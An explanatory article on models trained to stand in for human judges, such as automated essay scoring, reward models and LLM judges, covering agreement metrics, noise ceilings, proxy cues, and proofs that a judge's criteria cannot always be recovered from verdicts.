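# Using a trained model in place of a human judge, and how far it can recover the judge's criteria

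## Models of a judge and what it would mean to recover criteria

A model of a judge is a statistical or machine-learning model trained to predict the verdicts of a particular person or group. The judge may be a teacher marking essays, a doctor sorting patients, a magistrate setting bail or a volunteer choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Psychologists have fitted such models since the mid-twentieth century to study how experts think. Testing agencies and AI companies now also use them to do some of the judging. A judge's criteria are the considerations that actually affect the verdict, their weights and the way they combine. A model can match the verdicts closely without using these criteria. Recovering the criteria from the verdicts is a separate and usually harder task.

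Texas uses a trained model to score short answers and essays in its yearly test for public-school pupils, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). In spring 2024, this automated scoring engine gave a first score to about 9.7 million reading and writing responses, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. People then marked about 28 percent of the responses, and their scores replaced the engine's. The rest kept the engine's score. According to the agency's earlier plain-language account, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the training aims to "emulate how humans would score" each question.

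### Fitting a model, step by step

Training a model to stand in for a judge begins with collecting the judge's verdicts. For the Texas engine, the agency gathered 3,000 responses and had people score them in two rounds, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. The scorers followed a rubric, a written marking scheme under which an essay can earn up to three points for its ideas and up to two for its grammar, spelling and other conventions. During the 2024 test, the agency's contractor, Cambium Assessment, retrained the engine on new responses, about 2,500 to 8,100 for each essay question.

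Next, the builders turn each case into input for a model. They can choose cues, which are recorded pieces of information about the case. The Texas engine, for example, uses measures of syntax, spelling, grammar, text complexity, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features that capture some of the response's meaning. Alternatively, the builders can feed in the raw text and let training determine which features the model uses.

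Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to the verdicts. For essays, Cambium fitted one model to the first rater's scores and another to the second rater's. It combined their predicted probabilities to get a total, much as the agency adds up two human scores. Cambium used 70 percent of the responses to fit the models and set aside another 15 percent for combining models.

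The last 15 percent served as a test. A flexible model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so its predictions have to be tested on cases it has never processed. The agency requires the engine to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other. On short answers in a random sample, the engine matched the final human score 87.1 percent of the time, while two human readers matched each other 84.8 percent of the time. The engine's lead is less impressive because over a quarter of the sample had also been used to build and check it, and because the final score already included an expert's ruling wherever two readers had disagreed. The engine reached 87.8 percent on the cases that Cambium strictly held back, but most of those were responses on which both raters had agreed, and such responses are presumably easier to score. Comparing the engine with human readers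 is a rough way to allow for the noise ceiling, which is the best agreement any model could reach when judges differ among themselves.

### Ratings and choices

When the verdict is a rating, the simplest model is a weighted sum of cues:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is the value of one cue, each b is the weight on that cue, and b₀ is a starting value. For example, a model that rates essays might start at 0.5, add 0.004 for every word and subtract 0.1 for every spelling mistake. A 400-word essay with five mistakes would then get 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.6. Least squares, the usual way of finding the weights, picks the set that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings. Psychologists who fit such a weighted sum to one judge's verdicts on many cases call the method policy capturing. One of them, Paul Hoffman, called the result "paramorphic",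 meaning that it reproduces the verdicts without necessarily working as the judge's mind does.

Choices between two items need a different form. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With equal scores the chance is one half. A lead of one point makes it about 73 percent, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every item's score changes no prediction, and a score on its own has no fixed meaning. The builders choose the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the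 judge's actual choice. If the model gives an item an 88 percent chance, −log P is about 0.13 when the judge picks that item and about 2.13 when the judge picks the other.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its strong assumptions: preferences are never circular, a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and it doesn't matter which person chose. Real choices often violate these assumptions. If half the raters always prefer the longer answer and half always prefer the shorter, the best fit gives both answers the same score, as though everyone were indifferent.

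A neural network can replace the hand-chosen cues in either form. In the usual design for text, which Lambert describes, a language model reads the prompt and the answer and produces a long list of numbers, its internal representation of them, and a small added layer turns that list into one score. The added layer is itself a weighted sum, but it weighs quantities that the network formed during training and that nobody has named, so we cannot read its weights as the importance of spelling or of argument.

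Developers train a reward model on people's choices between an AI system's outputs, then use it to score new outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a chatbot so that its answers score higher on the reward model. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or tuned to give the verdict a person would give. It usually works from criteria written in ordinary language and often gives a justification with its verdict.

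### Three aims that are easy to run together

People may fit these models for different purposes. Some want to predict the next verdict. Others want to estimate how much each consideration counts, such as how many marks the judge deducts, on average, for a spelling mistake. Still others want to identify the reasons the judge acted on, which means making a causal claim that the verdict would have been different if a particular feature of the case had been different.

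Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, makes a similar distinction for statistics in general, between predictive modelling, descriptive modelling (which summarises associations in the data) and explanatory modelling (which tests causal claims). She complains that researchers often assume a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. With judges, the trouble comes from the opposite assumption, that a model which predicts well must have found the explanation.

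A model can predict a judge's verdicts without recovering the judge's criteria. In an invented example, a marker passes every essay that gives a reason for its claim and fails the rest. In the essays on file, the pupils who gave reasons also wrote more than 300 words, and the others wrote less. A model that uses only length will predict every verdict on file. It will also pass a test on held-back essays, because those come from the same pupils. Its error will appear only on a short essay that gives a reason or a long one that doesn't.

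| Essay | Gives a reason | Over 300 words | Marker | Length model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those on file | yes | yes | pass | pass |
| The other half | no | no | fail | fail |
| New: long and padded | no | yes | fail | pass |
| New: short and well argued | yes | no | pass | fail |

Length here is a proxy, a measurable feature that correlates with a criterion but is not the criterion itself. Adding the right cue to the model would not achieve the second aim either. If the model were a weighted sum of both features, least squares could put all the weight on reasons, all of it on length, or half on each, and the predictions for the cases on file would be identical. Real cues seldom overlap so completely, so the severity of the problem depends on how much they overlap.

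Something like this may happen with real essays. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compared scoring models with human raters of French. It found that on essays where the raters agreed only weakly, the models still relied on linguistic features, while the raters seemed to draw on other information as well. The evidence is correlational and does not identify that other information.

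The same failure is easier to see in models trained to imitate human actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking almost perfectly, the model learns to brake when the light is on, even though the driver braked for a pedestrian and the light came on as a result. The paper also reports another group's results from a realistic driving game. A model given the car's recent path was better at predicting human driving it had not been trained on than a model without that information. When the two models drove, the model given the path covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the collision counts varied widely.

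The same can happen with choices. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used a rule they had written to generate preferences between movements of a simulated robot that feeds a patient. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to more than 50,000 of these preferences, and it predicted 97.6 percent of unseen ones correctly. In nearly all the recorded movements the spoon approached from the front, and the model learned a signed difference in position instead of the distance to the mouth. By that measure, a spoon behind the patient's head scores higher than one at the lips. A robot trained to maximise the learned score succeeded in 60 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for one trained on the true rule.

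Shmueli points out that the best model for prediction can differ from the best model for explanation even without a misleading proxy. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts: variation in the verdicts that no model could predict, error from giving the model the wrong form (bias), and error from estimating its weights on a limited sample (variance). If a marker gives a little credit for a good title, and there are only fifty essays to learn from, the estimate of that small weight may be so unstable that a model without the cue predicts better. Anyone who chose between the two models by their accuracy on new essays would then leave out a criterion the marker uses.

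### Predicting the judge and predicting the outcome

All of this concerns the verdict, the judge's recorded output. The outcome is what later turns out to be true of the case. A magistrate's verdict is to release a defendant or not, and the outcome is whether the released defendant comes back for trial. (Older psychological papers call the outcome "the criterion", which is easy to confuse with the judge's criteria.) A model that predicted verdicts perfectly would repeat all of the magistrate's mistakes, so it would disagree with a perfect model of outcomes wherever the magistrate was wrong. Such mistakes are probably common, since a paper on criminal justice that the economist Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote cites evidence that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

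A model's formula does not show whether the model predicts a judge's verdicts or outcomes. The Bradley–Terry formula is used for human preferences, but Lambert notes that some developers fit it to pairs in which one answer to a problem is correct and the other incorrect. Those labels record outcomes, so the fitted scores carry no information about what any person prefers. Many essays and chatbot answers have no outcome to check against, so the judge's verdict is the only label available.

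### Why people build such models, and where the criteria come in

Saving money is the most obvious motive. The Texas Tribune reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year. In 2026 the Austin Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, with net savings of roughly $9.8 million. The counts differ, but both amount to a cut of about two-thirds. If the engine gives the right scores for the wrong reasons, the pupils harmed are those who write unlike the pupils in the training data. The engine passes responses with unfamiliar vocabulary to people, which should catch some of these cases. When Dallas sent back more than 5,000 tests for human rescoring, about a third came back with higher scores. This doesn't measure the engine's error rate, since districts decide which tests to send back and human scorers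 also disagree with each other, but it does explain why districts want to know what the engine rewards. Teachers also have a stake. One in Austin told the Chronicle that she makes sure her pupils know a machine will grade their essays, and pupils who know that may start writing to match the features the engine uses as proxies for quality.

Scale matters most in AI development, where a reward model may score far more answers than any group of people could read. A wrong criterion also does more damage there than in marking, because developers train the chatbot to raise its score. If raters liked thorough answers but the reward model learned to score answers by length, training will produce long answers whether or not they are thorough.

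Where human judges vary, one reason to use a model is consistency. Mullainathan's paper describes judges who treat the same type of defendant very differently from one another, and individual judges whose decisions change from one day to the next. A fitted model usually gives the same verdict on the same inputs. This is an improvement if the variation came from the judge's mood. But some of the variation may be a sensible response to hidden context, meaning anything that affected the verdict but was not given to the model, and removing that variation is a loss. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the judge's criteria.

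An audit needs to identify the judge's criteria rather than predict decisions. A court administrator might fit a model to past bail decisions to learn whether magistrates count a defendant's neighbourhood against them. If neighbourhood is merely correlated with a prior record that the data omit, even a very accurate model could lead the audit to wrongly accuse the magistrates. The model can also hide the practice if it assigns neighbourhood's weight to an innocent-looking cue that varies with it.

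## Measuring how closely a model agrees with its judge

Researchers usually summarize the agreement between a model and its judge in one number. Several measures are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same model because each leaves something out. In the formulas below, h is the human judge's rating of a case, m is the model's prediction for that case, and n is the number of cases.

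### Agreement case by case

Pearson correlation measures how closely the predictions follow a straight line when someone plots them against the ratings:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Here h̄ and m̄ are the averages. The result runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on where the line lies or how steep it is. Suppose a teacher rates five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. Each prediction is 2 plus half the rating, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the model overrates the worst essay by 1.5 points.

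Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the rank order of the cases, so it also ignores how far apart the scores are. Predictions of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5 for the same five essays have a rank correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.75. A school that only wants to pick out its best essays may need just the order.

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the size of the misses in points on the rating scale:

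RMSE = √[Σ(m − h)² / n]

In the first example the errors are 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their squares average 0.75, so the RMSE is 0.87. To interpret this figure, we need to compare it with the spread of the ratings. A model that gave every essay the average rating would have an RMSE of 1.41 here. RMSE also ignores the pattern of the errors. A model that is always one point too generous has the same RMSE as one that is a point too high on some essays and a point too low on others, though the first is much easier to repair.

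Research on essay scoring mostly reports quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the squared errors with those that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average (m − h)² for the actual pairs) / (average (m − h)² for random pairs)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than pairing the scores at random. Because of the squaring, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a close approximation that makes the link with correlation clear:

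κ ≈ r × 2·s(m)·s(h) / [s(m)² + s(h)² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

Here s is the standard deviation. The fraction equals 1 only if the predictions and the ratings have the same mean and standard deviation. In the first example the correlation is perfect but the fraction is 0.73, so the QWK is also 0.73.

Kappa can mislead when one verdict is rare, because it can be low even when the plain rate of agreement is high. If a marker and a model each fail four essays in a hundred, and only two of those are the same essays, they give the same verdict on 96 essays but kappa is 0.48. If they each failed half the essays and still agreed on 96, kappa would be 0.92. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) found that QWK can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the balance of the scores and the range of the scale.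 They recommend variants of another chance-corrected measure, Gwet's AC2.

### Agreement between distributions

All of these measures compare one prediction with one rating. When many people rate the same case, the spread of their ratings may matter too. If half the raters give an essay 1 and half give it 5, a model that predicts everyone will give it 3 matches the mean rating but misses the disagreement.

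A distribution distance detects this. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two lists of equal length, it is enough to sort both and average the gaps:

W = Σ|h₍ᵢ₎ − m₍ᵢ₎| / n

Here h₍ᵢ₎ and m₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values in each list. In the example every rating has to move two points, so the distance is 2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares shares instead. If p is the share of raters who gave a certain rating, q is the share the model predicted and a is the average of p and q, then

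JS = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/a) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/a)

with the sums taken over all possible ratings. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so the example scores 1. It ignores how far apart the ratings are. If all the raters said 1, a model that predicted 2 and a model that predicted 5 would both have a divergence of 1, whereas their Wasserstein distances would be 1 and 4.

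Neither distance depends on who gave which rating. If a researcher pools the ratings of many cases, the distances also don't depend on which case received which rating, so a model could get every case wrong and still have a distance of zero. The table shows all the measures for the teacher's five ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with the essays pooled for the last two columns.

| Predictions | Pearson | Rank | RMSE | QWK | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
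|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.83 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | undefined | 1.41 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.61 |

Comparing distributions case by case avoids the problem in the second row but requires many ratings per case, because three raters give only a rough idea of how opinions are split.

### The noise ceiling

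The standard way to estimate the noise ceiling comes from classical test theory, which treats a rating as the sum of two parts:

h = T + e

A rater's score for a case can be written as T + e, where T is the average rating the case would get from a very large pool of raters and e is the individual rater's error. T can be thought of as the raters' shared view. If the errors are random and independent, the correlation between two raters equals the share of the variance in ratings that comes from T. A model that predicted T perfectly would then have a correlation with one rater equal to the square root of the correlation between two raters.

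If two raters correlate at 0.64, for example, a perfect model of their shared view correlates with either of them at no more than √0.64 = 0.8. A model with an observed correlation of 0.72 is therefore close to the limit. Dividing 0.72 by 0.8 gives the disattenuated correlation, 0.9, which estimates how closely the model correlates with the shared view.

The model in this example agrees with a rater better (0.72) than a second rater does (0.64). This doesn't necessarily reflect a better understanding of the essays, because the second rater's score contains random error, while the errors in the many ratings used to train the model largely cancel out.

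Agreement between two people is therefore a poor ceiling, though researchers often use it as one. Uto derives two replacements for the common case in which a model is compared with the average of two raters, which contains less error than a single rating. If the raters correlate at 0.64, a perfect model could correlate with their average at about 0.88, and a model with as much error as one human rater would reach about 0.71. In a simulation with 1,000 essays and fairly noisy raters, the two raters had a QWK of 0.68 with each other, while the true scores had a QWK of 0.89 with the raters' average. A system that scored 0.70 on such data would exceed the agreement between the raters but remain well below 0.89.

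The correction depends on the errors being random. If all the raters are impressed by long words, that preference is part of T, and a model can reach the ceiling only by sharing it. When a model is trained to imitate one marker, that marker's stable habits can be mistaken for random error. A marker who always takes off a point for a weak ending will disagree with other markers, but a model can learn the habit. The ceiling for that model depends on how consistently the marker scores the same essays on two occasions, so agreement with other markers would set it too low.

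### PRMSE and the thresholds of educational testing

The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) builds the correction for rater error into the measure itself. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, proposed it for automated scoring. It compares the model's squared error in predicting T with the error from giving every response the average score:

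PRMSE = 1 − (average (m − T)²) / (variance of T)

Nobody can observe T directly, but a sample of responses with two human ratings each is enough to estimate rater error. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1 and the raters again correlate at 0.64. The shared view then accounts for 0.64 of the variance and rater error for 0.36. If the model's mean squared error against single ratings is 0.48, subtracting the 0.36 leaves an error of 0.12 against the shared view. Dividing that by 0.64 gives 0.19, and the PRMSE is 1 minus this, or 0.81. Without the correction, the model would seem to explain only 52 percent of the variance.

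Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They compared the same scores from one system with different pairs of raters. The system's correlation with the pair's average ranged from 0.69 for raters who agreed poorly with each other to 0.86 for raters who agreed well. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80. Testers often adjust for rater agreement by subtracting the system's agreement with humans from the agreement between two humans, and they call the difference degradation. This did not solve the problem, because some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones when the simulation paired different systems with different raters.

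For estimating PRMSE, Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses with two ratings each, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. With 100 such responses and poor raters, some of their estimates were around 1.6, above the measure's possible maximum of 1. The simulated raters made exactly the kind of random error that the formula assumes, so the paper leaves open how PRMSE behaves when some essays are harder to rate than others.

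Testing organisations often have to decide whether a model is good enough to use. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, trace the usual thresholds to guidelines that David Williamson and colleagues published in 2012:

- a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 between the model and human raters
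- a degradation of less than 0.10
- a gap between the average human and automated scores of less than 0.15 standard deviations

The reason given for 0.70 is that a model with that correlation accounts for about half the variance in the scores. That does not explain why half should be enough to decide a pupil's result. The thresholds are conventions, and a fixed threshold is harder to meet on tests where raters agree less. If two raters correlate at only 0.45, even a perfect model of their shared view can correlate at no more than 0.67 with one rater, so it fails. If they correlate at 0.90, a model that reaches 0.70 passes even though it captures only 54 percent of the variance in the shared view.

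Casabianca and colleagues tried to base a threshold for PRMSE on its consequences for pupils. They took a picture-description task from an English test, on which an automated engine had a PRMSE of 0.986, and deliberately made the engine's scores worse. On a shortened version of the test, the engine's original scores put 98.8 percent of pupils in the same proficiency level as human scores did. Adding enough noise to lower the PRMSE to 0.46 reduced this agreement to 90.0 percent. But two other distortions had different effects on agreement despite almost equal PRMSEs. Raising all the scores (PRMSE 0.66) lowered it to 92.2 percent, while exaggerating their spread (PRMSE 0.68) lowered it only to 98.7 percent.

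They suggest 0.70 as a minimum, with other evidence needed between 0.70 and about 0.95. This rests on a single task, and they admit that 0.70 appealed to them partly because people already used it for kappa. They also mention a task with a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25, so the two measures can lead to opposite decisions. They don't explain the gap, which might come from rounding or a small double-scored sample.

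### How many raters a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, measure a model by its rater equivalence, the size of the smallest human panel that predicts another rater's verdict as well as the model does. To find it, researchers set one rater's labels aside and score the model against them. They then draw one or more of the other raters, combine their labels into a prediction, and score that prediction against the same labels. Repeating this with many draws gives a curve of panel score against panel size, and the rater equivalence is the size at which the curve reaches the model's score. In the example with raters who correlate at 0.64, a model that correlates with a rater at 0.72 is equivalent to about two and a half raters if correlation is the score.

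Resnick and colleagues argue for scoring a model against one rater at a time instead of against a majority vote, which is the common practice. If 60 percent of people would call each comment in a set offensive, a model that always answers "offensive" agrees with 60 percent of individual verdicts, but it would appear to be right every time if scored against the majority vote of a very large panel. This advice is for questions on which opinions legitimately differ. Where an outcome exists, such as a biopsy result, they recommend scoring against that.

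They applied the method to three existing datasets. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 4.24 raters, and to 7.63 after they adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. A classifier of the credibility of news events was equivalent to 0.48 raters, about the same as asking one person about half of the events and guessing the rest from the overall average. Reddit votes, used to predict which of two images people would prefer, were equivalent to 2.39 raters, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

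These figures depend heavily on how the researchers combine the panel's labels. For the main results, they used a method that learns from the other cases how often a given set of labels, such as two positives and one negative, is followed by another positive, and predicts a positive with that probability. When they instead used the share of positive labels as the prediction, the human panels did worse and the value of the Reddit votes rose to 11.41 raters. A weak way of combining human opinions thus makes the model look better. The Wikipedia figure is also imprecise, because adding an eighth or ninth rater hardly improves a panel.

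### Tests for replacing human annotators

AI researchers often use an LLM judge in place of human annotators, the people who label data. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that the usual measures have no agreed threshold for justifying replacement. Their own test needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how close the LLM's label and that annotator's label are to the remaining annotators' labels on each item. The LLM beats the annotator if its label is at least as close significantly more often than the annotator's is, after an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. If the LLM beats at least half of the annotators, the test supports replacing them.

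Many datasets don't meet the condition that the same people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, therefore designed a test that ignores the annotators' identities. Its default procedure has five steps:

1. Collect at least three human labels and one LLM label for each item. About 100 items are often enough.
2. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and draw three human labels for each. Make a copy in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three.
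3. Calculate the agreement within each set using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.
4. Subtract the human-only agreement from the mixed agreement, then add a margin equal to 10 percent of the human disagreement.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times. The LLM passes if the result is above zero even at the fifth percentile, which means in about 95 percent of the repetitions.

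If the human annotators agree at 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay reliably above 0.56. On a set of ratings of summaries with that level of human agreement, panels that included GPT-5.6 Terra agreed at 0.54, which is too low.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, though this gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Results varied more between datasets than between models. In one dataset, the humans agreed at 0.90 and no LLM passed.

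The test did well in the only check against known correct labels. On a set of small photographs, it passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But because the test relies on human labels, it cannot detect mistakes that the LLM shares with the annotators. It is also uninformative when the annotators hardly agree. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

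A pass also applies to the pool of annotators as a whole, and may not hold for groups within it. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four LLMs passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When the researchers tested each of 13 demographic groups separately, only one LLM passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. An LLM can also pass by making the panel more uniform than a human panel, as happened in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. This uniformity is useful for getting one reliable label per item, but it is a fault if the aim is to reproduce the range of human opinion. A stricter version of the test, meant for that aim, fails an LLM that raises agreement too much.

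### Equal agreement from different cues

All of these measures and tests use only verdicts and predictions, not the cues that produced the predictions, so two models that make the same predictions always get the same score. In the extreme case of the invented marker who passes essays that give reasons, a model that uses reasons and a model that uses length both have a correlation of 1, an RMSE of 0 and a Wasserstein distance of 0 on the essays on file. Correcting for rater error would not distinguish them, and both would pass a replacement test.

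Two models can also have the same agreement score but make different predictions. If a length model and a spelling model each differ from the marker on ten essays out of a hundred, with no essay in common, both agree with the marker 90 percent of the time but disagree with each other on 20 essays. Resnick and colleagues give a related example about accuracy. If human labels are right 90 percent of the time, a classifier that is always right agrees with 90 percent of them. So does a classifier that is right only 80 percent of the time, if it repeats every human mistake and makes an equal number of its own. They warn against assuming that human and classifier errors are unrelated, because classifiers "may key on different features".

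Many models can fit a set of verdicts about equally well, and statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. Comparing the predictions of two such models is an easy way to find essays on which their cues lead to different verdicts. The marker's scores on those essays may then match one model's predictions better than the other's.

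## What can be proved about inferring criteria from verdicts

Looking at the essays on which two models disagree helps only if the data contain the cues each model uses. A short proof shows that when a judge uses a cue nobody recorded, judges with different criteria can produce identical data.

### Two judges with identical records

Suppose two doctors rate how urgently patients need a hospital bed. A is the patient's blood-test score, which is on file. H is how ill the patient looks, which nobody writes down. Each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and jointly normal scores link the two with a correlation of 0.6. The doctors rate as follows:

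Judge 1: V = 0.5A + 0.5H

Judge 2: V = 0.8A + e

Here e is normal random error with a variance of 0.16, unrelated to A and H. Judge 1 gives equal weight to the test and the patient's looks, while Judge 2 ignores looks and is slightly erratic.

To compare them, split H into the part that A predicts and a remainder, H = 0.6A + u. The remainder u is normal, independent of A and has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Judge 1's rating is then

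V = 0.5A + 0.5(0.6A + u) = 0.8A + 0.5u

The term 0.5u is normal and independent of A, and its variance, 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16, equals that of Judge 2's error. At every blood-test score, the two doctors' ratings have the same mean and spread. If the file held only A and V, data from a million more patients would not distinguish the two doctors.

Least squares gives A a weight of 0.8 for both doctors. This is correct for Judge 2. But if two patients look equally ill and differ by one point on the blood test, Judge 1's ratings differ by only 0.5. Statisticians call the gap omitted-variable bias, and it follows a simple rule:

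fitted weight on A = true weight on A + true weight on H × slope of H on A = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

The quality of the fit doesn't show whether the model has missed a criterion. The model explains 80 percent of the variance in both doctors' ratings, but the remaining 20 percent comes from a missed criterion for Judge 1 and from noise for Judge 2.

Other judges fit the same data. If a hidden cue H has a correlation of 0.6 with A, the true weight on A could be anything from 0.5 to 1.1, depending on the weight of H and the amount of random error. If the correlation is 0.89, the doctor might not use the blood test at all, since V = 0.89H produces the same records.

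Once H is recorded, a regression on both cues can tell the two doctors apart. It gives Judge 1 weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with no error left over, and Judge 2 weights of 0.8 and 0 with an error variance of 0.16. The regression can separate the weights because the cues are not perfectly correlated. Judge 2's leftover error could still include the effect of another unrecorded cue, and real verdicts nearly always leave some error.

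Asking each doctor to rate the same patients again would also help. Judge 1 would repeat every rating exactly, while Judge 2's two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.8 if the errors were independent each time. But a third doctor who uses 0.8A + 0.4G, where G is an unrecorded cue unrelated to A, would also repeat every rating, and this doctor's true weight on A is 0.8. Repeated ratings can therefore show that something stable is missing from the file, but not whether its absence has distorted the estimated weight on A.

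Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the model is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every explanation that fits the data leads to the same result there. For predicting ratings in the same hospital, it makes no difference which of the two doctors the model replaces. In a hospital where looks and blood tests are uncorrelated, the model's mean squared error would stay at 0.16 for Judge 2 but rise to 0.34 for Judge 1. An audit that used the model to measure how much doctors rely on the blood test would be wrong about Judge 1 even in the first hospital.

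### Hidden context and the Borda count

The patient's looks are an example of hidden context. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term for the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, facts that only the rater saw, and passing errors of judgement. Their main theorem describes what happens when developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to choices that depend on hidden context.

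The theorem uses the Borda count, named after a voting rule. An item's Borda count is its average chance of being the winner in a comparison:

BC(a) = average over all items c of P(a beats c)

An item's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to each item in the set, counting its chance against itself as one half. If there are unlimited comparisons, every pair appears equally often, and the model can give each item any score, then the fitted scores provably put the items in the same order as their Borda counts.

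The proof is short if we leave out the small penalty on large scores that developers often add. At the best fit, no small change to any item's score improves the predictions. For each item a, this requires

Σ P(model predicts a beats c) = Σ P(a actually beats c)

with both sums taken over all items c. The left side rises with a's score, and it is the same function of the score for every item. So an item that wins more often must have a higher score.

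Suppose 80 percent of raters rate item a at 6 and item b at 5, and the other 20 percent rate a at 0 and b at 10. In comparisons, a wins 80 percent of the time. Its Borda count is 0.65 against 0.35 for b, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks a first. Regression on the ratings estimates each item's mean, which is 4.8 for a and 6.0 for b, so it ranks b first.

The methods disagree because a comparison records which item won but not by how much. If the minority preferred b by a tenth of a point instead of 10 points, every comparison would come out the same, but a would have the higher mean. With these shares, b has the higher mean only if the minority prefers it by more than 4 points, which can't be determined from the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method can always recover the order of the mean scores from comparisons alone.

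The theorem assumes that a rater in a given context always picks the item that scores higher there. Real raters may be less consistent when the items are close, so their choices would carry some information about how strongly they prefer one item. If each rater's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, a would still rank first, but it would win about 58 percent of the comparisons instead of 80.

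Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for poor students. Comparisons would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out, although the poorer students need the information badly. But the answer with the higher mean is not always better. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. And a mean makes sense only if a 10 from one rater is worth the same as a 10 from another. Neither method recovers anyone's criteria here, since no rater in the example prefers b by 1.2 points.

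The model can also depart from the mean when the majority agrees with the mean on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three items:

| Share of raters | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean score | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Item a has the highest mean, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to each of the others. The fitted model nevertheless ranks b first, because b beats c 90 percent of the time. Without c, the model would have ranked a above b.

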